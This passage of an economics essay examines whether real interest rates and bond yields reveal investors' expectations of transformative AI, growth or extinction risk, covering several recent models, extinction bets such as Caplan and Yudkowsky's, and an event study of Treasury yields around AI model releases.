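| Metaculus | 0 | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| Metaculus | 1 | 16.34% | 12.47% |
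| Metaculus | 4 | 18.51% | 15.44% |

The model's effects are hard to believe in size. When households compete for AI labour, they start by saving about 80% of everything the economy produces, which Maresca himself calls extreme. The direction of the effect on the bond rate also depends on the narrow assumption that bonds don't count as wealth in this contest. If they did, households would want them as much as machinery, and the gap between the bond rate and the return on capital would close, so both would fall together. Maresca leaves open whether AI labour goes to the rich through markets or through politics, and political influence probably comes with wealth of any kind, including bonds.

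### Savers who cannot buy the winning assets

Maresca's 2026 paper reaches the opposite result. In the baseline version of its model, according to the abstract that Marginal Revolution reprinted, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free rate falls to near zero. The equity premium, the extra return shareholders earn over holders of safe bonds, rises from 6% to more than 20%.

In this model, some households own risky assets such as shares, which gain from AI, while others live on their wages and have no access to those markets. When the wage earners foresee that AI will replace them, they "increase their savings in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power", as quoted in Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*. They can put those savings only into safe assets, so the supply of lending grows and the safe rate falls. They are still smoothing their consumption, but they save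 more because they expect to be poorer.

The safe rate can be far below the growth rate. Suppose workers account for 60% of all consumption and expect their own consumption to fall by 1% a year, while total consumption grows by 11%. The owners' consumption must then rise by 29% in the first year. With impatience at 1% and γ at 1, the Ramsey rule gives a real rate of about 12% if we use total consumption growth and about zero if we use the workers' consumption growth. We would see the lower rate if workers set the price of bonds.

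Owners who expect to be 29% richer should want to borrow from the workers, which would push the rate back up. For the rate to stay low, either a limit on credit or the risk of the owners' assets must restrain this borrowing. The very large equity premium suggests that risk is at least part of the explanation. Workers without shares could also have too little money to move the market for thirty-year bonds, however much they want safe assets.

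The two papers differ in who can buy the assets that gain from AI. In the 2025 paper everyone can, so people who fear losing their wages buy capital and find bonds unattractive. In the 2026 paper many people can't, so the same fear leads them to buy bonds. Maresca writes that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities", and he does not regard the later result as a correction of the earlier one.

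The 2026 abstract describes the effect on yields as negative and muted for bonds of every maturity, even if AI spreads very fast. If that is right, long-term yields would hardly move when investors came to expect transformative AI. This may be the most awkward finding for anyone hoping to infer investors' beliefs from bond prices.

### Precautionary saving and disasters with survivors

Uncertainty leads to precautionary saving even when people expect to do better on average, because a dollar gains more value when consumption halves than it loses when consumption doubles. With γ at 1, a dollar is worth twice as much if consumption halves and half as much if it doubles. If both outcomes are equally likely in ten years' time, average consumption rises by 25%, but so does the average value of a dollar. With impatience at 1%, the ten-year real rate would be −1.2%, compared with 3.3% if consumption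 were certain to rise by 25%.

Individuals can face risk from AI even when their country is certain to grow. A translator may believe that AI will make her country rich but have no idea whether she will have a job. She cannot buy insurance against her profession disappearing, so she saves. Andrews and Farboodi note that economists knew before AI that such uninsurable risks raise demand for safe assets. They estimate that uncertainty explains very little of the fall in yields around the release of new AI models, but their estimate assumes that people can insure against everything.

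*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), by an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, models how fear of losing out to AI affects share prices. Each year brings a small chance of a singularity, a sudden leap in what AI can produce. Total consumption then jumps by 50%, but the typical household keeps only half of its previous share, so its own consumption falls by a quarter. Most of the gain goes to founders and other private owners, whose stakes the household cannot buy. It buys listed AI shares instead, because their dividends jump just when it becomes poorer. If the yearly chance is 1% and no singularity causes extinction, AI shares trade at 26.5 times their dividends and other shares at 13.3 times.

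Chen reports no interest rates, but his assumptions imply them, since a safe bond also pays when the household is poor. Let p be the yearly chance of a singularity and x the share of singularities that kill everyone. Compared with a world without singularities, the value today of a safe dollar next year changes by the factor:

(1 − p) + p × (1 − x) × 0.75^(−γ)

Chen sets γ at 4, so a dollar is worth 3.16 times as much to a household that has lost a quarter of its consumption, and nothing after extinction. With p at 1% and x at zero, the safe rate falls by 2.4 percentage points. If one singularity in five causes extinction, it falls by 1.7 points. The danger raises the rate only if more than about two thirds of singularities cause extinction. With γ at 1, the threshold is a quarter.

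These figures show only the direction and rough size of the effect. Even without a singularity, Chen's assumptions imply a safe rate of almost 13%, which is far too high. Chen discloses that AI agents wrote nearly all of the paper, and he warns in the preface that one proposition, about households that would block AI development, is incorrect as written. The calculation above does not use that proposition.

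### Wealthy households that save more

Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, changes the assumption that rich and poor save alike. Workers in his model spend everything they earn. Capitalists enjoy owning wealth for its own sake, so they save more as they get richer. Once the economy has settled down, the real rate is:

R = ρ / (1 + θW)

Here ρ is impatience, W is the capitalists' wealth and θ is how strongly they want to hold wealth. If ρ is 4% and θW is 1, the interest rate is 2%. If their wealth then triples, the rate drops to 1%.

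AI adds to this wealth because data centres do work that employees used to do, and their owners save much of the income. This saving lowers the interest rate, which makes it worthwhile to keep an even larger stock of capital. The economy can therefore settle with either little AI capital or a great deal. If it starts with little, well-informed investors would keep it there. It reaches the high-capital state only if investors overestimate the returns for a while, pay too much for AI companies and so finance a building boom. If they become disappointed too soon, the economy returns to where it started. If enough data centres have been built by then, share prices fall but the capital remains, wages are higher, and the real interest rate is permanently lower.

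During the boom, however, the real rate rises because capitalists have to put off their own spending to pay for construction. Rates are low only in the later state, so the yield on a thirty-year bond bought today would reflect both periods. Caballero does not estimate the size of the effect and calls his figures illustrations. Andrews and Farboodi describe his argument as being about the demand for safe assets, but the model in the July 2026 version of his paper has only one asset, a claim on capital, so the extra saving lowers the required return on everything.

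Caballero's model is consistent with the Ramsey rule. Outside the steady state, his real rate equals impatience, plus the growth of capitalists' consumption, minus a term for their wish to hold wealth, so growth still raises the rate one for one. In the steady state, the wealth term can't exceed impatience, so the rate can approach zero but not go below it. A reduction of a few percentage points couldn't offset the rise in rates from an expectation of 30% growth.

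### Safer government bonds

*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) treats government bonds as claims on future budget surpluses, which growth makes larger, whereas the argument from interest rates treats them as certain to pay. The paper relies on Congressional Budget Office estimates that if productivity grew 0.1 percentage points more slowly each year for a decade, tax revenue would be $572 billion lower and mandatory spending only $43 billion lower. Revenue falls by more because taxes rise and fall with incomes, while spending on Medicare depends mostly on how many people turn 65.

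Good news about AI should therefore make the debt safer. Kung and colleagues calculate that an extra 0.1 points of growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of federal debt, about 4% of its market value. If investors fully priced this in, nominal yields would fall by about 70 basis points. The estimate is rough, because the post later gives 101 basis points for the same scenario and uses two figures for how strongly revenue responds to growth. In its breakdown, 39 of the 101 points would come from lower expected inflation, and that part of the fall would not change the real rate.

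Kung and colleagues' calculation includes the rise in real rates that comes with growth. Without that rise, the gain in the value of the debt would be $2.5 trillion. Yields still fall in their account because the improvement in public finances outweighs the effect of growth on rates. This result depends on Congress preserving the fiscal gains. They note that the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a couple of years.

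Andrews and Farboodi looked for signs of this mechanism in the price of insurance against a US government default. If AI news made Treasuries safer, the insurance should have become cheaper around the release of new models, but its price mostly moved as usual. That counts against the explanation without ruling it out, since investors may worry less about outright default than about inflation. The effect is also limited, because better public finances can lower a yield only by removing the compensation for risk it already contains.

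### Growth that consists of new things

In January 2025, Marginal Revolution published an objection by the economics writer Nicholas Decker in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* Decker argues that "economic growth" covers both producing more of the same goods from the same resources and producing things that nobody could buy before. His example is the television, which has become both cheaper and much better. If goods improve in quality while their prices stay the same, a future dollar could bring more satisfaction than a dollar today. People would then want to save more, and rates would fall.

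Better quality alone usually doesn't raise the value of a future dollar. Suppose televisions become twice as good at the same price. A dollar then buys twice as much television, but viewers value each extra unit less because they already have more. If γ is 1, each extra unit is worth half as much, and the two effects cancel out. If γ is 2, it is worth a quarter as much, so a future dollar is worth half what it was. Better quality makes a future dollar more valuable only if γ is below 1.

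Decker's argument is much stronger for goods that meet a want nothing on sale today can meet. Imagine a treatment that adds thirty healthy years to a life and becomes available in 2040. Anyone who expects it has a good reason to reach 2040 with money in the bank, however rich she will be by then. If new goods of this kind raise the value of a dollar by v percent a year, the rule becomes roughly:

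r = ρ + δ + γg − v

To cancel growth of 10% with γ at 1, v would also have to be about 10% a year. Decker doesn't estimate v, and it is hard to see how anyone could in advance. But Chow and colleagues have accepted the possibility. The appendix to the June 2026 version of their paper, according to Andrews and Farboodi, lists models with a growing variety of goods among those in which real yields stay flat or fall as growth expectations rise. It also lists models in which people don't look ahead, and some in which they judge their consumption against a standard set by others.

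### What defenders reply

Halperin's main defence is the size of the effect. In his March 2026 interview with Mercatus Center, he was certain that growth of 10% or more would raise rates. Maresca's model, in a draft dated a few days later in April, has 11% growth and a safe rate near zero, so the two disagree about a case Halperin considers easy.

The corporate borrowing Halperin mentions, such as Meta's bond of about $27 billion, could also push rates up even if households save more. Cowen made a similar argument in a 2024 column, suggesting that AI able to do the work of billions of people could raise investment by 5% or more of US GDP. Andrews and Farboodi reply that the falls in yields around new model releases are evidence against this, and they cite older work in which good news makes firms delay projects they cannot undo. Horwich's Minneapolis Fed article *How is AI influencing interest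 rates?* (2026) reports that building data centres pushes rates up but that weaker housing investment is offsetting this for now.

The standard result can hold even if some people own no shares. Andrews and Farboodi note that Chow and colleagues reach similar conclusions in some models where people cannot insure against every risk. The most important question is whether savers expect to get any of the gains. Halperin hopes that governments would share out some of the "bonanza", and Chen's model shows how much that could matter. In his more extreme case, total consumption rises tenfold while the typical household's consumption halves. A 30% tax on the AI owners' consumption would leave the household with three and a half times what it had before, even if the government wasted more than a quarter of the money. Households that expected such a transfer would save less because they would expect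 to be much richer, as in the Ramsey rule. The direction of interest rates therefore depends partly on what savers think future governments will do.

### Reading a low rate

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), which predates all of these models, claimed that a one-year real rate of 1.2% in May 2023 was "utterly at odds" with artificial general intelligence within twenty years. The Ramsey rule doesn't support this claim, because a one-year rate depends on growth and danger over the next year. In Maresca's table, the one-year rate stays at about 3% when λ is 0, although the households expect transformative AI within decades. The one-year rate becomes informative about AI decades away only if people are already competing to own capital.

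| If this mechanism is at work | A low real rate today could mean | It is still evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Race to own capital | Investors do not expect AI to replace wages soon | Claims that investors expect automation soon |
| Workers cannot buy shares | Very little, since yields hardly respond to AI | Extinction without a period of lost wages first |
| Singularity that leaves most people poorer | Investors fear losing out, perhaps with some risk of extinction | Claims that AI disasters mostly kill everyone |
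| Wealthy households save more | The boom has not begun, or buyers of long bonds are looking past it | Very fast growth |
| Growth makes public debt safer | Investors expect somewhat faster growth and sounder public finances | Growth so fast that it swamps this effect |
| New goods worth saving for | Investors expect AI to create them | Extinction, because the dead buy nothing |

Extinction risk still raises interest rates under all of these mechanisms, but most of them also push rates down, which can hide its effect. A given interest rate is then consistent with a higher chance of extinction. If impatience and ordinary growth each add one percentage point to the rate, a thirty-year real rate of 2.75% implies at most a 20% chance of extinction over those thirty years. If fear of losing out to AI lowers the rate by one point, the maximum rises to 41%.

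A low rate therefore counts most against the view that AI will kill everyone suddenly, without first making people poorer. It counts much less against the view that AI could either impoverish people or kill them. Suppose an investor accepts Chen's numbers and sees a 1% chance of a singularity each year, with a 50% chance that a singularity would kill everyone. She would put the chance of extinction within thirty years at about 14%, yet she would still accept a real rate 0.65 percentage points lower than an investor who expects no singularity.

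## Why a correct bet on extinction does not pay

Economists disagree about which way AI would push the real interest rate, but both sides usually assume that bond prices reflect what well-informed investors expect. That assumption is safe only if someone can profit by correcting a wrong price.

### How traders correct a wrong price

Suppose a bond that will pay $1,000 in today's money in thirty years sells for $552, a real yield of 2%. A trader thinks the yield should be 5%, which would make the bond worth $231. She borrows the bond and sells it for $552. If the yield soon rises to 5%, she buys the bond back for $231, returns it to its owner and keeps $321 before costs. Her sale pushes the price down a little, and other traders who reach the same conclusion push it down further.

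Traders can usually profit from a correct bet without persuading anyone else. Someone who expects a company to do better than others think can hold its shares and collect dividends when the profits arrive, even if nobody ever agrees with her.

Chow and colleagues estimated that if long-term real rates were three percentage points too low, traders could make about $1 trillion by betting against US Treasuries alone. They note that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has said publicly that he made such a bet. They also warn that rates could move the other way first, forcing a trader to close her position at a loss.

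Waiting for the bet to pay off is also expensive. One forum reader found that borrowing shares to short the fund Chow and colleagues suggested cost between 4% and 6.4% a year. By their rough estimate, a three-point rise in real rates would cut the fund's price by 60%. Ten years of borrowing fees at 5% a year would use up most of the short seller's gain.

A profit on this trade wouldn't show that the trader was right about AI. The thirty-year real interest rate rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.75% in March 2026, which made a new promise of an inflation-adjusted payment in thirty years about 29% cheaper. Short sellers gained from that rise whatever caused it.

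### When the winner cannot spend the money

The best-known objection to reading AI forecasts from bond yields comes from *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines* (2023), by a forum member who posts as Jakob. (EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, and AGI is artificial general intelligence.) Jakob accepts for the sake of argument that transformative AI will either kill everyone or make everyone enormously rich. He imagines a machine that will pay its owner $100 on the day after transformative AI arrives. The day before it arrives, the machine is worthless, because its owner will soon be dead or too rich to care about $100. Nobody will buy it a day earlier either, because they could not resell it. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day, so the machine is worthless now, even if everyone knows it will pay.

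Similarly, a short position in government bonds makes money before transformative AI arrives only if other investors become convinced in time that it is coming. Jakob concludes that the trader is betting on when ordinary savers will notice, and that a trader who is right about AI can still lose money.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of AI extinction, made much the same argument in reply to Chow and colleagues. Mowshowitz (2023) sums it up in *On AI and Interest Rates* by asking how you would collect and, if you did, how you would spend the money. Yudkowsky's example is a bond trader who believes that everyone will soon die. If she bets on it and is right, she dies without being paid, and if she is wrong, she is embarrassed and loses her job.

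In the discussion under their forum post *AGI and the EMH*, Chow and colleagues reply that this argument would rule out betting against any wrong price, since every trade depends on the price eventually reaching the correct level. But a company's profits or a bond's final payment will reward a trader who was right even if she never convinced anyone, whereas extinction removes the payment and everyone who could make it. Their reply works much better for dangers that become obvious years in advance, because frightened investors would then move prices while the early traders could still enjoy the gains.

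Chow and colleagues accept that the trade fails if an AI kills everyone overnight, but they say that anyone who refuses to bet for this reason must believe both that the takeover would be very sudden and that markets absorb information slowly. Jakob thinks neither belief has to be so extreme. He suggests that transformative AI could be ten years away and that the world might realise this only one to three years before it arrives. A trader who knew the truth today would then have to hold her position for seven to nine years, paying fees throughout, and would have little time left to spend her winnings. The economist Joel Becker, another participant, found it odd to be confident that even the few traders needed to move prices would miss such a change. Jakob agreed that prices would become turbulent in the final year, so he counts calm markets as some evidence against transformative AI within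 months.

Unlike a correct bet on extinction, a correct bet on a boom does pay. But after ten years of 30% growth, with γ at 1, a trader would need to win about $14 for every dollar she risked. One commenter objected that rich people may still want to be richer than their neighbours. Jakob answered that if money remains that valuable after the boom, people also have a good reason to keep saving for it, and real rates need not rise much. This is a serious problem for the argument from interest rates, but less so if growth accelerates gradually, because traders could then collect their profits in the early years, when growth was perhaps 5% and money still mattered.

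### Spending instead of trading

An investor who expects extinction can still act on her belief by saving less or borrowing more. Chow and colleagues stress that she benefits even if the market never corrects itself, because she can spend the money right away. Short-selling doesn't give her money to spend right away, because the broker normally holds the proceeds as security.

One person's spending hardly affects the world's supply of savings. Jakob estimates that the world saves between a quarter and a third of its output each year, which is at least $25 trillion if output is about $100 trillion. Someone with $1 billion who spent it all within ten years would reduce that saving by $100 million a year, or 0.0004%. Jakob thinks tens of millions of people would have to save less before interest rates changed. He therefore thinks real rates reflect the opinions of the upper middle class in America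 and Europe more than the judgment of the best-informed investors.

Borrowing large amounts is also difficult. Lenders rarely give people unsecured loans for fifteen or thirty years, and a mortgage requires a house. Mowshowitz, a blogger and former trader, took out a thirty-year mortgage at 2.5% in 2021 and reported two years later that it had made him more money than all his other income since. He says he did it mostly for reasons other than AI, though AI made him more eager to borrow and to borrow more.

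Even people who could borrow freely might gain little from it. A forum commenter considered a woman who has $5 million to spend over fifty years and learns that the world has a 50% chance of ending in five. With an interest rate of zero and γ = 1, her best plan is to raise her spending from $100,000 to $182,000 a year for the first five years, then spend $91,000 a year if she survives. This large change benefits her only about as much as spending 3% more in every year she lives. Fees or an interest rate above zero could easily make it not worthwhile.

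Other people may ignore the danger and plan only for survival. Another commenter defended this by comparing it to card games, where a losing player should "play to her outs", that is, assume the next card will be one that can save her. In his example, a person believes there is a 50% chance that the Earth will explode tomorrow, and can take $1 million today in return for handing over a $1.5 million holiday home the day after tomorrow. If she plans only for survival, she loses $500,000. She gains from the deal only if she can get enough enjoyment out of $1 million in a single day.

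Many people who fear extinction would gain so little from changing their plans that they may leave their savings alone. Interest rates can therefore stay low even if people don't weigh the odds and payoffs of a bet.

### What traders are paid to know

Other objections concern what bond traders think about and whether anyone pays them to think about AI. The critic who argued that no analyst is paid to distinguish a 1% chance of the world ending from a 10% chance was responding to Chow and colleagues' companion post on share prices. He expects share prices to be right relative to one another, because clients reward traders for picking shares that do better than others, but he does not expect the general level of interest rates to be right.

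Many fund managers are paid to predict interest rates, and they could profit from a correct forecast of extinction risk. If investors put the chance of extinction within thirty years at 10% instead of 1%, a thirty-year bond should be about 9% cheaper, and a manager who had sold in time would make a large gain. But she gains only if other investors revise their estimates before her clients lose patience. Managers therefore have an incentive to bet on a danger that the market will recognise within a year or two, but almost no incentive to bet on one that nobody will recognise until it is too late.

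The most popular comment under the forum post made the stronger claim that traders had not estimated the probability of transformative AI at all. The commenter guessed that trading firms' internal messages would contain almost nothing about AI timelines and interest rates. He argued that prices can reflect only what traders have thought about, so the low real rate of 2023 did not reflect a judgment about AI.

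Chow and colleagues replied that many people in finance were thinking about advanced AI. Cathie Wood, who runs an investment firm, expected artificial general intelligence within six to twelve years and said it could raise annual growth to between 30% and 50%. Masayoshi Son of SoftBank raised $100 billion for a technology fund on the view that superintelligence would arrive by 2047. Chow and colleagues also argue that the best-informed traders set the price, whatever the majority believes, because they have the most to gain and so trade the most.

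Wood and Son are weak examples for this purpose because both put their money into companies. A commenter who had talked to many investors who expect powerful AI soon said that most of them do the same, because shares in AI firms offer better returns than a bet on interest rates. Mowshowitz gives the same reason. These investors' beliefs could therefore raise Nvidia's share price without affecting thirty-year bonds.

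Many employees of the trading firm Jane Street know the arguments about AI risk, but one commenter in the discussion said that nobody there uses the firm's money for interest rate bets that last for years. Mowshowitz adds that AI makes almost no difference over the period of a typical Jane Street trade. Traders' knowledge of a danger is not enough to move a price if they can't profit from acting on it. This is also the best answer to the objection that traders would never pass up so much money, because they have no profit to make if extinction comes without warning.

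### A contract on extinction

The same flaw is more severe in a prediction market on extinction. A trader who puts the chance of human extinction by the end of 2040 at 30% should still pay nothing for a contract that pays $1 if it happens, because she would be dead and no exchange would be left to pay her. In the formula price = E[M × Y], the payment Y is 1 only after extinction, when the discount factor M is zero, so the price is zero.

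A trader who expects extinction should still bet against it, because that contract pays in every outcome where she is alive to collect. A trader who thinks extinction is impossible should make the same bet, so the price of the extinction contract tends towards zero whether traders put the chance at 1% or 90%. The price may settle a few cents higher, because traders won't tie up 98 cents until 2040 to earn two cents. Some people might also buy the contract hoping to sell it to someone more frightened. Neither motive is much evidence of how likely extinction is.

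A correct bet can pay out if the event leaves survivors. Chow and colleagues would like to see contracts on long-run economic growth, which winners could collect on, though the money would matter less to them after a boom.

### Paying the pessimist first

Bryan Caplan got around the missing payment by having the optimist pay at the start and the pessimist repay more later if the world survives. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives the terms that he and Yudkowsky agreed in January 2017. Caplan paid $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI that escapes human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030.

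Under the terms, the world has not ended if biological humans remain on the surface of the Earth, so Yudkowsky would still owe the money after a disaster that killed nine people in ten. The debt passes to his heir if the heir inherits more than $200 from him. Yudkowsky also asked Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky strongly hoped to lose and was trying to use Caplan's perfect record of winning public bets to keep the world alive.

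Financially the bet is a loan. Money that doubles in 13 years grows by about 5.5% a year, and the inflation adjustment makes that a real rate. For a pessimist who has no cheaper way to borrow, the bet is worth taking if extinction is likely enough. Suppose that, leaving extinction aside, he considers 2% a fair real rate, so that $100 in 2017 is worth $129 to him in 2030. If p is his probability of extinction by AI before then, he expects to repay (1 − p) × $200. The bet benefits him when:

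(1 − p) × 200 < 129

At a 2% discount rate, the bet looks worthwhile to Yudkowsky if he puts the probability of extinction, p, above about 35%. But if a bank will lend to him at 2%, the bet is a bad deal whatever he believes. He would repay neither lender after extinction, and if the world survives he would owe the bank $129 for the same loan, instead of $200 to Caplan.

Caplan's side of the bet is even weaker evidence about the risk of extinction. If he intended to save the $100 anyway, a 5.5% loan to a trustworthy borrower was better than a 2% bond however worried he was, because both would be worthless after extinction. He describes the bet as primarily one that real rates will stay below 5.5%. He would have accepted the same odds on the world ending from any cause, since he couldn't collect if it ended.

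Greg Colbourn, whose name Caplan spells Colburn, later made two bets that used the same method on harsher terms. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*, Vasco Grilo (2024) describes giving €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, Colbourn must pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or a charity Grilo chooses. The table compares this bet with both of Caplan's, using the same 2% rate to find the probability at which each would start to benefit a pessimist who can't borrow elsewhere.

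| Bet | Paid at the start | Owed if humanity survives | Real interest a year | Worth taking above an extinction risk of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 in 2030 | 5.5% | 35% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 after 2027 | 21% | 46% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 in 2030 | 19% or more | 46% |

Colbourn put the chance of extinction by the end of 2027 at a little under 50%, so Grilo's terms were roughly fair to him. Other forum members told him he could get better terms on an ordinary loan. He replied that banks had turned him down because he has no steady income, and that loans secured on his cryptocurrency cost about 10% and might go above 15%. He also said his main motive was to show how seriously he takes the danger. The bet is therefore good evidence of his sincerity, but its 21% interest rate is a poor guide to his exact probability.

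Larger bets raise a problem of trust. Colbourn offered to bet up to $250,000, but he had been told that a contract secured on his house would probably not be enforceable. Locking up the repayment with a third party would protect the optimist, but a pessimist who locks up $200 to receive $100 has less to spend before extinction than if he had never bet. The bet therefore works only if the optimist trusts the pessimist to repay years later, and a pessimist who expects to die soon has little reason to protect his credit.

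Caplan says he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years. Part of the reason is that lenders are cautious and people gain little from spending their money sooner. If many people made such bets with reliable borrowers, the price of the bets would be an interest rate on unsecured loans. One of Colbourn's critics made this point by comparing the market for his bet to the market for four-year personal loans.

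### Disasters that leave someone to pay

Ordinary trades can pay off if an AI disaster leaves people, courts and companies in place. Besides cyber-security shares, which fear of hacking has already lifted, The Economist suggested in a September 2026 article, reprinted by Hindustan Times, betting against the likely victims, for example through credit-default swaps on regional banks' debt. It described such strategies as untested.

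A credit-default swap is insurance on a loan. The buyer pays a yearly fee, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. Suppose the fee is $1 a year for each $100 of a bank's debt, and lenders would lose $60 of every $100 in a default. If the fee just covers the expected loss, the yearly chance of default is $1 divided by $60, or about 1.7%. That figure includes every cause of default, from bad property loans to a run on deposits. To find out how much of it is due to AI, a trader would have to compare banks that differ in their exposure to hacking but in little else.

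Insurance would be a more direct measure, but The Economist reported that the market for AI risk has been slow to develop. Insurers were finding it hard to cover even the physical risks of data centres, and the start-ups hoping to fill the gap were tiny. Insurers hold back because they can't quantify the threat, so their refusal to quote a price doesn't show whether the danger is large or small.

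The seller must also still be solvent when the buyer makes a claim. Suppose investors see a 1% yearly chance that an AI-enabled attack ruins a bank, with a loss of $60 for each $100 of debt. Protection for $100 of that debt should cost about 60 cents a year. If there is a 50% chance that the same attack would also bankrupt the seller, the protection is worth only about 30 cents, even though the risk to the bank is unchanged. Worse disasters are more likely to bankrupt the seller, so buyers have less reason to pay for protection against them, and no reason to pay for protection against extinction.

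## How bond yields move when new AI models are released

Economists' models disagree about whether AI should raise or lower real interest rates. Andrews and Farboodi looked at US government bond yields around 30 dates when a leading laboratory released a new AI model. Long-term yields fell around those dates, whereas Chow and colleagues' theory predicts that they would rise if the releases made investors expect faster growth or a higher risk of extinction.

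### How an event study works

An event study measures how a price changes around the dates when a particular kind of news came out. A single date is of little use, because bond yields also respond to inflation figures, central bank decisions and other news that week. Over many dates, unrelated news should push yields up about as often as down. Any average change may then come from the news under study, provided nothing else regularly happens at the same time.

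Andrews and Farboodi used major releases by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI from November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to December 2025. They chose these four laboratories because their models were most often near the top of Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. Sixteen of the 30 release dates fall in 2025.

For each release, the analysis covers yields from 15 trading days before to 15 after, and also from 30 before to 30 after (about six weeks on either side). Starting before the release allows for leaks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had access to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before the public did. Continuing afterwards allows for the time investors take to work out what a release means. For example, the heavy selling of Nvidia's shares in January 2025 came a week after the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released R1.

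Windows this long overlap. On 6 August 2025, investors were one day past the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and one day short of OpenAI's GPT-5. A simple average would count that day's change in yields twice, once for each release. Andrews and Farboodi instead use a regression that splits the change between the two:

change in yield on 6 August = α₊₁ + α₋₁ + other news

Here α₊₁ is the typical change one day after a release and α₋₁ is the typical change one day before. The regression estimates one of these changes for each day in the window, and their sum is the total change around a typical release. The method assumes that every release has the same effect and that the effects of neighbouring releases add up. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that this solution is imperfect.

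### How strong the evidence is

In simple averages, Treasury yields fell by more than ten basis points at some maturities and were still lower 30 trading days after a model release. A fall of ten basis points raises the price of a bond that makes a single payment in thirty years by about 3%. Most of the fall began 10 to 15 days before the release. Yields on inflation-protected Treasuries (TIPS) also fell, so a change in expected inflation can't be the whole explanation.

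There are only thirty release dates, and yields move a good deal for other reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi ran two tests of whether chance could produce falls of this size. In the permutation test, they picked random trading days, matching the number of real releases in each calendar year, and repeated the whole calculation 5,000 times with these placebo dates. This assumes that the timing of releases within each year is effectively random.

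The time-shift test does not assume that release dates are independent of each other, since one laboratory's release might prompt a rival to hurry. It keeps the real release dates and slides the series of yields backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days. It does assume that yields behave the same way throughout the period. Because it needs 199 days of data after the last release it uses, it leaves out the eight latest dates and is more likely to miss a real effect.

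Both tests produce a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the real one if releases had nothing to do with yields. Andrews and Farboodi tested twelve yields, seven on ordinary Treasuries and five on TIPS, and with that many tests, at least one result has a good chance of looking significant by luck. They corrected for this by comparing the most extreme of the twelve changes with the most extreme of the twelve in each placebo run.

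With 15-day windows, the corrected p-values are 0.039 for the permutation test and 0.080 for the time-shift test. With 30-day windows, which Andrews and Farboodi chose as their baseline, they are 0.132 and 0.150. Researchers usually ask for a p-value below 0.05 and treat values between 0.05 and 0.10 as weak evidence, so only one of the four results passes. Someone who picks the better window after seeing both should double its p-values, which gives 0.078 and 0.160.

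This is suggestive evidence that yields fall around AI releases, but a sceptic could reasonably put it down to chance. The effect could be real despite the weaker result for the 30-day window, which includes about twice as many days of unrelated news as the shorter one. If daily changes are independent, that makes the total change about 40% noisier.

### Releases that brought forecasts forward

Disappointing and impressive models should affect investors differently. To separate them, Andrews and Farboodi used a Metaculus question on when the first general AI system will be announced. The system must pass a demanding Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human, do well on tests of knowledge and have general robotic abilities. For each release, they compared the median forecast 15 trading days before and after. The forecast date moved closer around 17 releases, which they call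 "faster", and further away around 13, which they call "slower".

| Corrected p-value | Permutation, 15 days | Permutation, 30 days | Time shift, 15 days | Time shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 releases | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 "faster" releases | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 "slower" releases | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The falls in yields are concentrated around the "faster" releases, where the evidence is considerably better. Yields did not move unusually around the "slower" releases.

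A clear result in one group but not in the other doesn't prove that the groups differ, especially when the second group is smaller. Andrews and Farboodi also ranked all 30 releases by how far the forecast moved and by how far yields moved, and measured how well the two rankings agree. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship. For ten-year TIPS over the 15-day window, the correlation is 0.61, with a corrected p-value of 0.003, so the releases that brought the forecast forward most tended to have the largest falls in yields. Over the 30-day window, the relationship almost disappears, and the corrected p-value is 0.441.

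Yields did not rise around the "slower" releases, although they should have if investors buy bonds when AI progresses faster than they expected and sell when it progresses more slowly. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that all the releases were good news about AI, and that the "slower" ones were just less good. They looked at another Metaculus question, on whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040. The average probability rose by 1.3 percentage points around the "faster" releases and by 0.5 points around the "slower" ones. This evidence is weak because forecasters had put the probability above 95% since autumn 2023, which left it little room to rise afterwards. Almost all of the difference between the two groups comes from releases in 2022 and 2023.

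Using Metaculus to sort the releases weakens the claim that the bond market is an independent check. Bond traders are useful as a check because most have no tie to AI research. The people who answer a Metaculus question about general AI are volunteers who follow the subject, and some may belong to the circles whose estimates the market is supposed to test. Their forecasts don't affect the yields, and random sorting mistakes would shrink any difference between the groups rather than create one. But the conclusion that traders responded to faster progress depends on the forecasters' judgment of which releases showed it. Without that judgment, only the weaker results for all 30 releases remain.

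The falls in yields around "faster" releases hold up fairly well in other checks. Silicon Valley Bank's failure on 10 March 2023 could have affected the result, because it came four days before OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released its first Claude model. But dropping any single date makes little difference. Dropping two or three leaves the direction the same, though some combinations make the result insignificant. When Andrews and Farboodi controlled for surprises in economic data, stock market volatility and the tone of the news, the falls remained significant for longer maturities. The falls are also unusual compared with placebo dates drawn from Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports or Treasury auctions.

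By contrast, the S&P 500 and Nvidia's share price mostly moved as they did around random dates. This is a little surprising, since Nvidia sells chips to several of the laboratories and its shares should respond to any important news about AI. However, its price may already have reflected good news.

### Translating the falls into growth and extinction risk

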